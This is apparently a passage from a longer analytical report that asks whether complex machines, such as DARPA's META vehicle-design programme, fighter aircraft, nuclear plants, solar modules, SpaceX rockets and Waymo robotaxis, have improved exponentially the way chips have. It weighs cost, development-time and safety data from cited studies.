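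The best support for Whitney's emphasis on power comes from microscopic machines, which have moving parts but carry very little power. Manufacturers make them with much the same processes as chips. *Structured Design Of Microelectromechanical Systems* proposes designing them in a hierarchy compatible with ordinary chip design, starting with a library of elements for motion sensors and similar mechanisms. A discussion published by the National Academies acknowledges that design software for full-sized machines had fallen short of expectations, but notes that chip-like fabrication imposes a structure that makes microscopic ones easier to simulate. So moving parts are not in themselves an obstacle to modular design.

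Whitney explains why machines are harder to divide into independent parts than chips, but he gives no figure for how much slower they should improve, which is what a forecaster would most want to know. MRI scanners improved quickly despite their powerful magnets because computing improved, and better computing could also improve a robot's vision without any change to its motors.

### Chips that run hot

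Chips began to lose some of their modularity as their power rose. Whitney discussed overheating only briefly in the 2002 version of his paper but gave it several pages in 2005. He describes the years from about 1978 to 1990 as a golden age, when someone who understood logic could design a chip without knowing much about electricity. After that, standard library elements wasted too much space on crowded chips, and designers again had to consider the electrical behaviour of closely packed wires.

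Heat was a bigger problem. It spreads from one part of a chip to the next and then into the rest of the computer, even between parts the designers didn't connect. Laptop makers resorted to heat pipes and multiple fans, and Intel, which had once only sold them processors, began advising them on cooling. Whitney took this as confirmation of his argument, since chips were becoming more like machines for the reason he had given.

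The argument also has a limit. Transistor counts on chips kept growing after clock speeds levelled off, so a technology can become less modular and still improve exponentially by one measure while it stalls by another.

### Designing a vehicle like a chip

In December 2009, DARPA invited proposals for a programme to change how defence companies design complicated machines. The call for proposals, DARPA's *META* (2009), excluded research that promised only gradual improvement and stated that the programme would end with an advanced aircraft or ground vehicle, developed much faster than usual. META became the design part of a larger programme called Adaptive Vehicle Make.

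Warwick and Norris (2010), in *Is It Time To Revamp Systems Engineering?*, reported on a programme that aimed to cut development time by a factor of five to ten. Engineers usually design a vehicle, build a prototype, test it, find out what goes wrong and redesign it. Failures often occur where two parts meet, and engineers discover many of them only in testing or later. Paul Eremenko, who ran the programme, wanted a library of tens of thousands of component models, each specifying in advance how the component affects its neighbours. Many people in the industry were sceptical.

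Sztipanovits, Bapty and colleagues (2015), in *The META Toolchain*, the final technical report on META from Vanderbilt University, describe the resulting method. In outline, it works like this:

1. Engineers make a computer model of each component, such as an engine or a gearbox. The model covers its shape, its physical behaviour and how to manufacture it, and records the conditions under which the model is valid.
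2. Designers start from one workable vehicle design and specify alternatives for its parts and layout.
3. Software discards the combinations that break simple limits, simulates the remaining ones with simplified equations and saves the most detailed physics for a few finalists.
4. Virtual test benches, which are requirements written as programs, score each candidate automatically. Other tools look for situations in which a design would break a safety rule, or estimate the probability that it will perform as required.
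5. A separate factory receives the finished digital design and sets up its machines and work instructions to build it.

The last step copies the division of labour between companies that only design chips and foundries such as TSMC that manufacture them. DARPA called its foundry iFAB. Eremenko described it as a programmable factory that could build any ground or air vehicle from its digital description, though people would do some of the final assembly by hand. Before settling on a design, designers would also get cost estimates and warnings about parts that were hard to make.

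Sztipanovits and colleagues at Vanderbilt agreed with much of Whitney's diagnosis. Engineers usually divide a design by discipline, with separate models for heat, structure and electronics, but the team acknowledged that these are rarely independent in tightly coupled machines. META's developers left the coupling in place and tried to include the interactions in the models, so that designers would discover conflicts on a computer rather than in a prototype.

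Whether that can work depends mainly on how well engineers can simulate side effects. Whitney was pessimistic because fatigue, cracks and corrosion can start from details too small to model or even detect, and he thought simulations of even a single kind of behaviour were poor approximations. The Vanderbilt team thought engineers could avoid much of the difficulty by choosing a suitable level of detail for each question. Better computers help their case, but a faster simulation doesn't help much if nobody has measured the property that causes the failure.

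### The FANG challenge

DARPA tested the method in public with FANG, the Fast Adaptable Next-Generation Ground Vehicle, a planned amphibious military vehicle. In 2013, DARPA held a three-month competition to design the drivetrain, the parts that move the vehicle. More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams took part. They submitted 51,424 candidate designs, more than any company could build and test as prototypes, and software scored each one against the requirements. A further exercise in 2014 covered the hull.

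The large number of candidates matters in theory, because a coupled design needs many more attempts for each improvement. But a high score shows only that a design works according to the models. Sztipanovits and colleagues wrote that analysis with unvalidated component models is meaningless, and they did not compare the competition's scores with tests of a finished drivetrain.

META's most tangible product was OpenMETA, about 1.5 million lines of code that connected some 29 open-source and 8 commercial engineering programs. Engineers had previously moved data between many such tools by hand, which was slow and caused mistakes. In 2013 the Vanderbilt group founded a company, Metamorph, to develop the software further. By 2015 it was working on electronic design tools for Google's Ara smartphone, and the university was running trials with manufacturers including General Motors and Raytheon.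 The company's start in electronics may support Whitney's view, since he would expect the method to work best there.

Sztipanovits and colleagues acknowledged several unsolved problems. The library of vehicle components was too limited to have a wide effect, and the software slowed down when it had to combine many highly detailed models. The planned joint design of vehicle and factory was incomplete because designers and manufacturers still described products at such different levels of detail. The tools dealt mainly with performance and some aspects of safety and reliability, so engineers would have had to check requirements such as security by other means. The team also called for much more data to measure how much the method helped.

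The programme therefore never demonstrated its fivefold gain on a complete vehicle. The nearest result is a computer simulation of the development process by Olivier de Weck of MIT, who sat on the programme's strategy panel. According to a summary in the forum post *Systems Engineering and the META Program*, the simulated project finished 4.4 times as fast as the real one had with traditional methods. This is a useful estimate of what META could achieve if it worked as intended, but it doesn't test whether the component models would have predicted a real vehicle's faults.

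### Why no vehicle seems to have followed

The evidence does not show whether technical problems or a lack of money ended the effort. Sztipanovits and colleagues describe the drivetrain and hull exercises but no complete vehicle, and they don't explain why the work stopped there. They thank three successive programme managers, the last for guiding the programme "to its conclusion", and mention neither a failed vehicle nor a budget cut. The forum poster infers that META lost its funding when Adaptive Vehicle Make ended, but the only reason given is that the larger programme seems to have finished without a vehicle.

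The unsolved problems could plausibly explain why DARPA stopped. With a small library and an incomplete link to the factory, a full vehicle would probably have needed much conventional design and testing, which would have reduced the gain in speed. But DARPA could also have stopped for unrelated reasons. META therefore provides no evidence that anyone has designed a vehicle the way chips are designed, and only weak evidence that it can't be done.

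Engineers still face the problem that META tried to solve. *Automating Innovation* (Oerlemans, Westerhof and Hofman, 2025) describes a "combinatorial explosion" of possible components, materials and connections in high-tech machines, which makes it impossible to examine every design. A machine with ten subsystems and ten options for each has ten billion possible versions. FANG's 51,424 candidates would be about one in 200,000 of those, so even a very fast automated search needs either good guidance or parts that engineers can choose separately.

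## Have aircraft, power stations and rockets followed an exponential?

Aircraft, power stations and rockets have all followed an exponential on some measure, but only solar modules have become much cheaper every year for decades. Airliners stopped getting faster around 1960. Fighter aircraft and American nuclear power stations became more expensive, and the price of reaching orbit hardly changed for thirty years before it fell sharply. The slow cases fit the objection that integration holds machines back. But their makers also had demanding customers, strict regulators and few units to learn from, so integration may not be the only cause.

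### The speed of aircraft

In 1953 the US Air Force's Office of Scientific Research plotted the speed of the fastest flying machines to date, to help decide what kinds of aircraft to fund. *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, Kevin Kelly's essay on The Technium, gives record speeds of 60 km/h in 1905, just over 1,000 km/h in 1947 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. Kelly quotes the author Damien Broderick, who says the curve implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969.

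People who trust exponential curves like to tell this story, but the arithmetic doesn't work for steady growth. From 1905 to 1947 the record rose by about 7% a year. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, or 23 times the 1953 record, and at 7% a year aircraft would have reached it around 2000. To reach it in four years, the record would have had to more than double every year. The Air Force's analysts must therefore have assumed that the growth rate itself would rise, or have included rockets, since the German V-2 had already flown at more than 5,000 km/h. In any case, Sputnik went up on a rocket, and aeroplanes have never come close to orbital speed.

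Airliners have not become faster for more than sixty years. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 km/h, as new airliners do today. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde flew at more than 2,000 km/h from 1976 to 2003, but only two airlines bought it.

Other measures kept improving after aircraft stopped getting faster. Passenger capacity times speed, one of the measures that Magee and colleagues used, rose by 12.2% a year from 1926 to 1975. The later gains came from larger aircraft. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that the fuel the average new airliner burned for the same transport work fell by about 1.3% a year between 1968 and 2014. Kelly writes that aircraft are not improving exponentially in size, speed or fuel efficiency. He is right about speed,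 but a steady 1.3% annual fall in fuel burn is still exponential, although at that rate fuel efficiency takes more than fifty years to double.

Kelly argues that exponential progress happens mostly in technologies that engineers can scale down, where energy matters little. He repeats Gordon Moore's joke that if air travel had progressed like chips, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the Earth in 20 minutes on five gallons of fuel, but would be the size of a shoebox.

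### Augustine's law

Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former Pentagon official, found that the price of a fighter aircraft had risen exponentially, quadrupling every ten years since 1910, or growing about 15% a year. If this continued, he joked in 1979, the whole US defence budget for 2054 would buy a single aircraft, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share.

Augustine did not adjust his prices for inflation or for the number of aircraft the services bought. *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* (Eskew, 2000) adjusted for both, using 17 fighter and attack aircraft delivered between 1950 and 1980. Eskew compared the price of roughly the hundredth unit of each model, so that all were at a similar point on the experience curve. After inflation, prices rose by 5% a year. Once he also allowed for weight, top speed and the number of aircraft built per year,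 the unexplained growth was 3.3% a year.

Johnstone (2022), in *Augustine’s Law*, extended the comparison to 23 aircraft, including the F-22 and the F-35. He found real growth of 6.6% a year per aircraft since 1949 and 4.4% a year per pound of weight. He also had performance scores from a 1980 study, which combined payload, range, speed, manoeuvrability and other qualities into one number. A fighter with a score of 20 was supposed to be worth two with a score of 10. Dividing his estimated prices by these scores gives a rough measure of value for money:

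| Generation of jet fighter | Average year of entry into service | Price of a 30,000-pound fighter (2018 dollars) | Average performance score | Price per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1950 | $12.0 million | 3.9 | $3.1 million |
| Second | 1957 | $21.2 million | 9.6 | $2.2 million |
| Third | 1965 | $27.4 million | 13.4 | $2.0 million |
| Fourth | 1977 | $50.7 million | 20.2 | $2.5 million |
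| Fifth | 2011 | $113.2 million | no score | |

Performance rose fivefold in 27 years, a respectable exponential growth rate of about 6% a year. But the price rose almost as much, so a dollar bought only about a fifth more performance in 1977 than in 1950. Even that overstates the gain, because the table holds weight constant and real fighters became heavier. Augustine had claimed that cost correlated more closely with time than with performance. Johnstone disagrees, because differences in score account for about 85% of the variation in price.

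People still dispute whether the law holds. Augustine said in 2010 that prices were "right on target", and *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes continued rapid growth, citing an average of $140 million for an F-35. But Johnstone calculates that Augustine's trend would have put the price of a fighter at $6.24 billion by 2019, about forty times the actual price. Since 1980 prices have risen by about 4% a year before adjusting for inflation, and by less than 1.5% after. (Johnstone's conclusion describes the 4% as adjusted for inflation, but his calculation doesn't make that adjustment.) The slower rate is based on only three new aircraft, so the trend could easily change again.

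### Why fighters became expensive

Military aircraft of every type, including trainers and cargo aircraft, have become more expensive, according to RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008). RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, blames the demand for stealth and lower weight, along with regulations that protect American industry, workers' health and the environment. A press summary, *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), puts the increase at 7% to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation. It also reports that the F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems to integrate and used software for 40% of its functions, while the F-35 has 130 and uses software for more than 90%.

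Falling production probably also raised fighter prices. In Johnstone's data, manufacturers built about 510 first-generation fighters a year but only 33 fifth-generation ones. Eskew estimated that doubling yearly output lowers the unit price by about a quarter. If that also holds for newer aircraft, the drop in output alone would have nearly tripled the price. The price of a fighter of fixed weight rose about ninefold, so lower output would account for about half of the increase on a logarithmic scale. But the Pentagon bought fewer fighters partly because they cost more, so lower output was not entirely an independent cause of the price rise.

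Airliners are a useful comparison because their makers face similar engineering problems but sell to companies that want to make a profit. Johnstone found that airliner list prices per pound rose by 2.0% to 2.4% a year after inflation between 1960 and 2019, about half the rate for fighters. The comparison is rough, since airlines rarely pay the list price and airliners don't need stealth or weapons. It suggests that military requirements and purchasing explain much of the growth for fighters, but that complicated aircraft tend to get more expensive even without them.

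Todd Harrison, a defence budget analyst, told Time that the market forces that normally push prices down "don't exist in defense". CSIS makes a similar argument, citing a 2009 DARPA study that found almost no cost growth in cars and chips despite large gains in performance. A modern car combines many engineering fields, so this is good evidence that combining them need not raise costs. But fighter makers, unlike car makers, can't build the same model hundreds of thousands of times or accept some extra weight.

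### Do aircraft take longer to develop?

DARPA promoted its META programme with a chart of development time against complexity, measured in parts and lines of software. In the chart, aerospace projects took longer as they became more complex, while development times for cars and chips stayed short. Augustine, however, had written that the time needed to design and build an aircraft had hardly changed in forty years.

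*Acquisition Cycle Time* (Tate 2016), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, covers about 100 major US weapons projects. The median time from the start of a programme to its first operational use had been about eight years since the late 1980s, with no upward trend for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles or space systems. Only the most expensive programmes were taking longer, and these are the ones politicians and journalists notice. Budget overruns were also concentrated in a few programmes. *Air Force Major Defense Acquisition Program Cost Growth* (Leonard and Wallace 2014), a RAND report, attributes most of the Air Force's overruns to three space programmes and the F-35A.

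Johnstone found that fighters fielded after 1990 took much longer to develop than earlier ones. This is compatible with the previous finding, because the F-22 and F-35 are among the most expensive programmes. The third new fighter, the F/A-18E/F, is harder to explain, because it took 137 months from the start of the programme to the first delivery even though Johnstone regards it as an incremental upgrade with mostly inherited electronics.

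Eskew would have predicted a development time of 135 months. He uses price as a stand-in for complexity. In his sample, each extra million dollars of unit price, in 1990 dollars, added about 1.7 months to development, so a $40 million aircraft took over four years longer than a $10 million one. The two aircraft that inherited major technology from earlier projects took about 33 months less than their price would suggest. This is encouraging for robot makers who can build on an existing machine, but the evidence comes from only two aircraft.

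The clearest link between complexity and time comes from space probes. Gene Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation rated probes from 0 to 1 on the complexity of their instruments, propulsion, data links and destination. Tate gives the fitted curve, with c for the complexity rating:

development time in months = 20.1 × e^(1.72c)

A probe with a complexity rating of 0.2 takes a little over two years to develop, and one with a rating of 0.8 takes more than six and a half. Complexity accounts for about 72% of the variation in development time. Nearly all the missions that failed partly or completely were ones that NASA had tried to develop faster than the curve predicts. Fox, Boito and colleagues (2004) found in *Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* that the time and cost of testing had also risen largely in step with complexity.

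If complexity takes time and weapons have become far more complex, typical programmes should have slowed down. Tate suggests that design and manufacturing methods improved at about the same pace as complexity, which kept development times steady. Such improvement is real progress, but a graph of development times would not show it. Tate also acknowledges a less flattering explanation for the constant median, which is that the Pentagon cancelled the projects that tried to go too far beyond what engineers could do, so they never entered the statistics. Between 1995 and 2009, the Army spent only about a quarter of its development funds on programmes that produced something it could use. The Marine Corps started looking for a fast amphibious troop carrier in 1995 and in 2016 did not expect one before 2025.

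Tate also thinks software is becoming the limit. The largest programmes contained at least a hundred times as much software as thirty years earlier, and software productivity has grown much more slowly. Because software now connects every part of a machine, engineers can't develop it as a separate module. They also tend to discover conflicts late. In avionics, according to *Meta model application for consistency management of models for avionic systems design* (2021), engineers often first combine subsystems when they build a prototype, and correcting mistakes then is expensive.

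Schedules are an imperfect measure of technical difficulty, because managers can trade time against money, so two equally difficult projects can take different amounts of time. *Telling Time* (Pickar and Franck, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary project of two sequential tasks, each taking one or two periods. A manager who hires the second team early may have to pay it to sit idle, and one who hires it late may lose a period.

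### Nuclear power stations and solar modules

Nuclear construction in the United States is the best-known case of a technology that became more expensive with experience. In a 2020 paper in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed five decades of cost data. They found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first ones, the reverse of what Wright's law predicts.

More than half of the increase in nuclear plant construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick concrete and steel shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulations explain only part of that increase, and much of the rest came from slower work on site. In recent plants, labour productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had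 expected.

The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion instead of the planned $14 billion or so. Builders have to fit thousands of pipes, cables and supports together in one place, in a fixed order, and a late design change in one system can stop work on several others. So the problem is partly coupling, both between parts of the reactor and between steps in its construction.

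The cost of building nuclear plants hasn't followed the same course everywhere. A 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs rose only moderately in France and fell in South Korea, where one utility repeatedly built similar reactors. Critics objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. If those figures are roughly right, a reactor's complexity doesn't by itself make costs rise, and how a country organises construction matters a great deal. But even South Korea's costs fell more slowly than those of solar modules.

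When Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar modules would cost roughly 15 cents a watt in 2030, prices had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980. By 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about 10 cents a watt. Prices had fallen by around 17% a year from 82 cents in 2013, even before adjusting for inflation. Some of the drop reflects a glut that forced manufacturers to sell at a loss, so prices could rise again for a while.

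In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik broke down the earlier fall in the cost of solar modules, from 1980 to 2012. Greater module efficiency was the largest direct cause, contributing almost a quarter of the fall. Of the broader drivers behind these direct causes, research and development was the most important over the whole period, and larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. Most of the improvements did not require redesigning a whole power station.

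Solar manufacturers repeat their work far more often than reactor builders do. A solar farm with a peak output of one gigawatt, close to that of a large reactor, needs about two million 500-watt modules. The reactor produces several times as much electricity over a year, because the sun doesn't always shine, but its builders take a decade to build one. A module factory gets feedback on a change within weeks.

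Comparing solar modules with complete nuclear plants is a little unfair, however, because a module is only a component. A home solar installation in the United States costs roughly $3 a watt, and the modules make up about a tenth of that. Most of the rest goes on labour, permits, sales and other equipment, and these costs have fallen much more slowly.

### Complexity and customisation

Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt wrote *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, the review that traces differences in cost trends to design complexity and the need for customisation. They use these two properties to sort clean energy technologies into three types:

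- Type 1 technologies are relatively simple and standardised. Solar modules and LED lamps are examples, and their costs have fallen fast.
- Type 2 technologies lie in between. A manufacturer of wind turbines, for example, makes a complicated machine in series but adapts it to different wind conditions.
- Type 3 technologies are complex and customised. They include nuclear power stations, and their costs have fallen slowly or risen.

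A nuclear power station is both complex and customised, so its record alone can't show which of the two matters more.

Complexity and customisation may not go together in robots. A humanoid robot is complex, but a manufacturer could make a million identical ones, as car makers do. A robotic production line may use simpler machines, but engineers usually have to adapt it to one factory. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of American cars fell by about 8% a year, which suggests that standardisation can make up for a good deal of complexity. The classification is too coarse to predict how fast costs will fall for any of these machines. Its success in explaining past cases is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a technology is easier to label complex once its costs have failed to fall.

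### How launches became cheaper

Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that putting a kilogram into low orbit cost $18,500 on average between 1970 and 2000, with little downward trend. SpaceX's Falcon 9, which first flew in 2010, brought this down to about $2,700, based on its list price of $62 million and maximum payload of 22.8 tonnes. Carrying that much takes all the rocket's fuel, leaving none to recover the booster, its large first stage. If SpaceX recovers the booster, the payload is smaller and the price per kilogram is nearer $3,500.

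A long plateau followed by a drop of more than 80% is not a steady exponential. The pattern looks more like McNerney's simulations of designs with a single bottleneck, although a new company using different methods could also produce it.

Reuse explains less of the price fall than people often assume, because SpaceX was already advertising the $62 million price in 2016 and didn't fly a used booster until March 2017. The original savings came from developing and building the rocket cheaply. CSIS describes a NASA review that put SpaceX's development costs at $400 million, including the smaller Falcon 1. When NASA entered Falcon 9's specifications into the cost model it shared with the Air Force, the model predicted $3.98 billion for a normal government programme and $1.7 billion for a more commercial one.

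This comparison is a rare chance to separate the customer's effect on cost from that of the engineering. In the model, commercial management would have cut the estimated cost by a factor of about 2.3, and SpaceX spent less than a quarter of that lower estimate. Old-fashioned government purchasing can therefore explain a large part of the high cost of rockets, but SpaceX also did something that the model's commercial option did not capture. In all three cases, the rocket combined much the same number of engineering fields.

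### More flights or a better rocket?

Falcon 9's launch record is often cited as an exponential. Yearly launches grew from 18 in 2017 to about 165 in 2025, or 32% a year. Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports sustained growth of 38% a year, which he calls very high for a complex technology. His figure is for the total number of launches to date, which rose from 46 at the start of 2018 to 582 at the start of 2026. That total would have kept growing even if SpaceX had flown the same number of rockets every year.

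These figures don't measure how much the rocket itself improved. Its maximum payload more than doubled between the first version of 2010 and the one SpaceX settled on in 2018, but has changed little since. Its list price fell by roughly 2% a year after inflation between 2016 and 2024, when it was about $70 million. So in the years when launches grew fastest, customers saw only slow improvement in payload and price.

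SpaceX itself gained much more than its customers did. It has flown some boosters more than 30 times, and in 2020 its founder Elon Musk put the marginal cost of a launch with a used booster at about $15 million. Because the company had few competitors, it had little reason to pass the savings on. It used the cheap launches for its own Starlink internet satellites, which, according to Brooks, account for about half of all flights. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't show up in launch prices, although the number of launches exaggerates it.

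The V-2 shows that a rocket's flight count can be a poor measure of its technology. Brooks notes that Germany fired 3,172 armed V-2s in the last eight months of the war in Europe, about 400 a month. No modern orbital rocket comes near that rate. Germany reached that rate because it was desperate and mass-produced a rocket that didn't have to reach orbit or come back.

*Moore's Law and Space Exploration* is another attempt to find Moore's law in space, but its measure has a problem. It fits trends to the average lifespan of the satellites that stopped working in each year, and a related article in The Space Review calls the results "broadly consistent" with Moore's and Wright's laws. The first satellite, Sputnik, was launched in 1957, so no satellite that failed in 1965 could have been more than eight years old. The average was therefore bound to rise in the early decades, even if engineers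 had not learned to make satellites last longer.

### Starship

SpaceX's next rocket, Starship, is a good test of whether the company can repeat its success with a much harder design. It is the largest rocket ever flown, and SpaceX wants to recover and reuse both stages. The upper stage has to survive re-entry at nearly orbital speed, which Falcon 9's booster never reaches. Engineers have little room for trade-offs because a heavier heat shield reduces the payload and a lighter structure is more likely to break.

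SpaceX flew eleven tests of the full Starship rocket between April 2023 and October 2025. In October 2024 it caught a returning booster with two mechanical arms on the launch tower, which nobody had done before. It then lost three upper stages in a row in the first half of 2025, before two largely successful flights later that year. As Brooks points out, Starship had not reached orbit by 1 January 2026. His own predictions about SpaceX, made eight years earlier, have so far proved too optimistic, though he writes that some might call them pessimistic.

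His point is fair, but it understates how advanced the rocket was. SpaceX aimed some of these flights just short of orbit so that a ship with a failed engine would fall back into the ocean instead of circling the Earth out of control. Still, at the start of 2026 Starship had not launched a working satellite. Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first flight, about five years after SpaceX announced it in 2005.

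### Repetition, cheap tests and control of the design

Solar modules and Falcon 9 rockets are both made repeatedly. SpaceX puts nine nearly identical engines on each booster and a tenth, slightly different one on the upper stage. So it builds a fair number of engines even in a year with few launches, and can improve them in small steps.

Solar manufacturers and SpaceX could also run tests cheaply. A solar manufacturer can change one production line and compare the results with the others. SpaceX practised landing boosters after launches that customers had already paid for. Other companies would have let these boosters fall into the sea, so a crash cost SpaceX little more than the landing equipment. In McNerney's model, progress depends on the number of attempts, including failures, so being able to fail cheaply is a large advantage that the builders of a nuclear power station lack, because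 they can't afford even one failure.

Control by a single firm is a less consistent explanation. SpaceX designs and builds most of Falcon 9 itself, so when a change to the engine requires a change to the tanks, its engineers don't have to negotiate a new contract with a supplier. They can change several parts at once more quickly, though the parts are still coupled. Solar modules, however, became cheap in an industry of competing firms that buy materials and machines from each other, as chipmakers do. Single control probably matters most when the parts of a design are tightly coupled, which they aren't in a solar module.

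Starship had all three advantages and still progressed more slowly than SpaceX had hoped. Each test uses up far more hardware than a Falcon landing attempt did, since until 2025 every flight needed a new booster and a new ship. Even so, Starship is the best evidence here that integration is difficult in itself. No government department wrote its specifications, and although SpaceX complained about slow launch licences, the ships it lost in 2025 failed for technical reasons.

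### Do regulation and requirements explain the slow cases?

Government procurement and regulation explain a good deal of the high cost. In NASA's cost model, the way governments buy rockets more than doubles their cost, and the cost of fighters has risen about twice as fast as that of airliners. Safety rules made nuclear plants more expensive, but the containment building shows that regulation was only part of the problem. Tate argues that a weapon with a lot of new software would take years to develop even if Congress abolished all the red tape.

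Requirements and integration are also hard to separate, because a requirement can create coupling between parts. To make a fighter stealthy, engineers must consider the wing shape, engine intakes, surface materials and weapon placement together. When a machine must be lighter, designers have to give several jobs to one part, as Whitney described for car transmissions.

Tate's list of weapons the Pentagon can get quickly supports this view. It includes existing commercial products, upgrades that fit within a vehicle's spare weight and power, and new systems for which the customer accepts ordinary performance in all but one or two respects. His example of the last is the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft. All of these leave engineers fewer connections to redesign.

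Customers find it hard to stick to such limits. The US Air Force wanted to escape Augustine's law with uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside its fighters, and originally aimed for $3 million each. Eight years later, according to CSIS, the Secretary of the Air Force expected the programme's successor to cost $25 million to $30 million per aircraft. That is still a tenth of the estimate for a new crewed fighter, but the expected price had risen about tenfold before the aircraft entered service.

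## How fast have self-driving cars progressed?

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of what faster chips and better AI can do for a complex machine. Thirteen years passed between DARPA's last race for driverless vehicles and the first driverless taxi service open to the public. Scattered figures suggest that the cars' reliability and cost have improved at rates not far from those of chips. Rides grew about fivefold a year until 2025 and have grown much more slowly since.

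A car is a fairly easy machine to automate. Engineers can add cameras, radar and a computer to an ordinary car without redesigning its engine, and Rodney Brooks points out that the computer only has to control the steering, motor and brakes. The added parts handle information and draw little power, so if Whitney is right, they should have little effect on the rest of the car. Most of the difficulty is in the program, which has to handle whatever happens on the street.

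### From the desert to Phoenix

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.3 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won. Two years later, six vehicles finished a 60-mile course through the streets of a disused air base, where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars.

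Between the first two races, the best distance rose 18-fold in 19 months, doubling about every four and a half months. If that rate had continued, a car would have driven more than a million miles without help by the end of 2010. But the starting figure came from one car that broke down early, so almost any success in the next race would have looked like explosive growth.

Google hired several of the engineers and began its own project in 2009, which became the company Waymo in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service in the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. For comparison, ASML took thirteen years to get from its prototype EUV machines to the first phone with an EUV-printed chip.

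Carmakers had expected much faster progress. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for taxi services by 2021, and in 2017 General Motors planned large-scale driverless taxis for 2019. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In 2017 Brooks compiled a list of twenty forecasts by executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of them as fulfilled. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote workers help it. But several of the companies gave up. General Motors shut down its robotaxi company Cruise in December 2024, a year after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and Cruise wasn't open about it.

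### The robotaxi companies in 2026

Waymo is far ahead in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (Dimauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*) and was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas (UA.News, *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*). Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 of the vehicles are in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, together about two-thirds of the fleet (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

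Amazon's Zoox uses vehicles it designed without steering wheels. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks described its San Francisco service in mid-2026 as larger than before but still small and not really open to the public. He also wrote that every Tesla robotaxi still had a person in a front seat or in a car following behind. In October 2025, Musk had announced that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later he said the fleet would double, which meant about 60.

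Chinese companies have reached a similar scale to Waymo's, so driverless taxis do not depend on one firm's methods. Baidu reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, roughly Waymo's figure six months earlier. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had about a thousand robotaxis around the end of that year.

### Crashes per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death.

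The company calculates these figures by multiplying the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas by its own mileage and comparing the result with its actual crashes, whoever was at fault. In the data to March 2026, Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes than expected, a reduction of 94%, which implies about 3 crashes where about 50 were expected. With so few crashes, luck makes a noticeable difference. If crashes happen independently, three are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 82% to 99%, even before allowing for errors in the human crash rate.

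Waymo's researchers did most of this research, though some of it has passed peer review. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* summarises a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of crash reports and also found large reductions. However, Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only three or four in 270 million miles. That is too few to show how much safer Waymo is in the worst crashes.

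The data are better evidence that the cars are safe than that they are improving. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million, 220 million and 270 million miles of data. But these figures are cumulative, so recent progress shows up slowly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026), the company has reported fewer crashes per million miles every year since 2023. Its total crashes in Los Angeles County still tripled in 2025, as the fleet grew. About 80% of the crashes reported there in 2026 caused no apparent injury.

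### How often people have to help

California makes companies report how often a test driver takes over from the computer. Waymo's cars drove about 1,200 miles per takeover in 2015 and about 30,000 in 2020, an improvement of nearly 90% a year. In 2021 the figure fell to about 8,000 because Waymo had moved much of its testing to the crowded streets of San Francisco. The measure depends heavily on where a company chooses to drive.

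Driverless cars still get help from people. Brooks describes customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who advise a confused car, and gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The remote staff don't steer, but they give instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Brooks writes that companies don't advertise how often this happens, and that people believe it is every few miles. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric because it will determine whether the business makes money.

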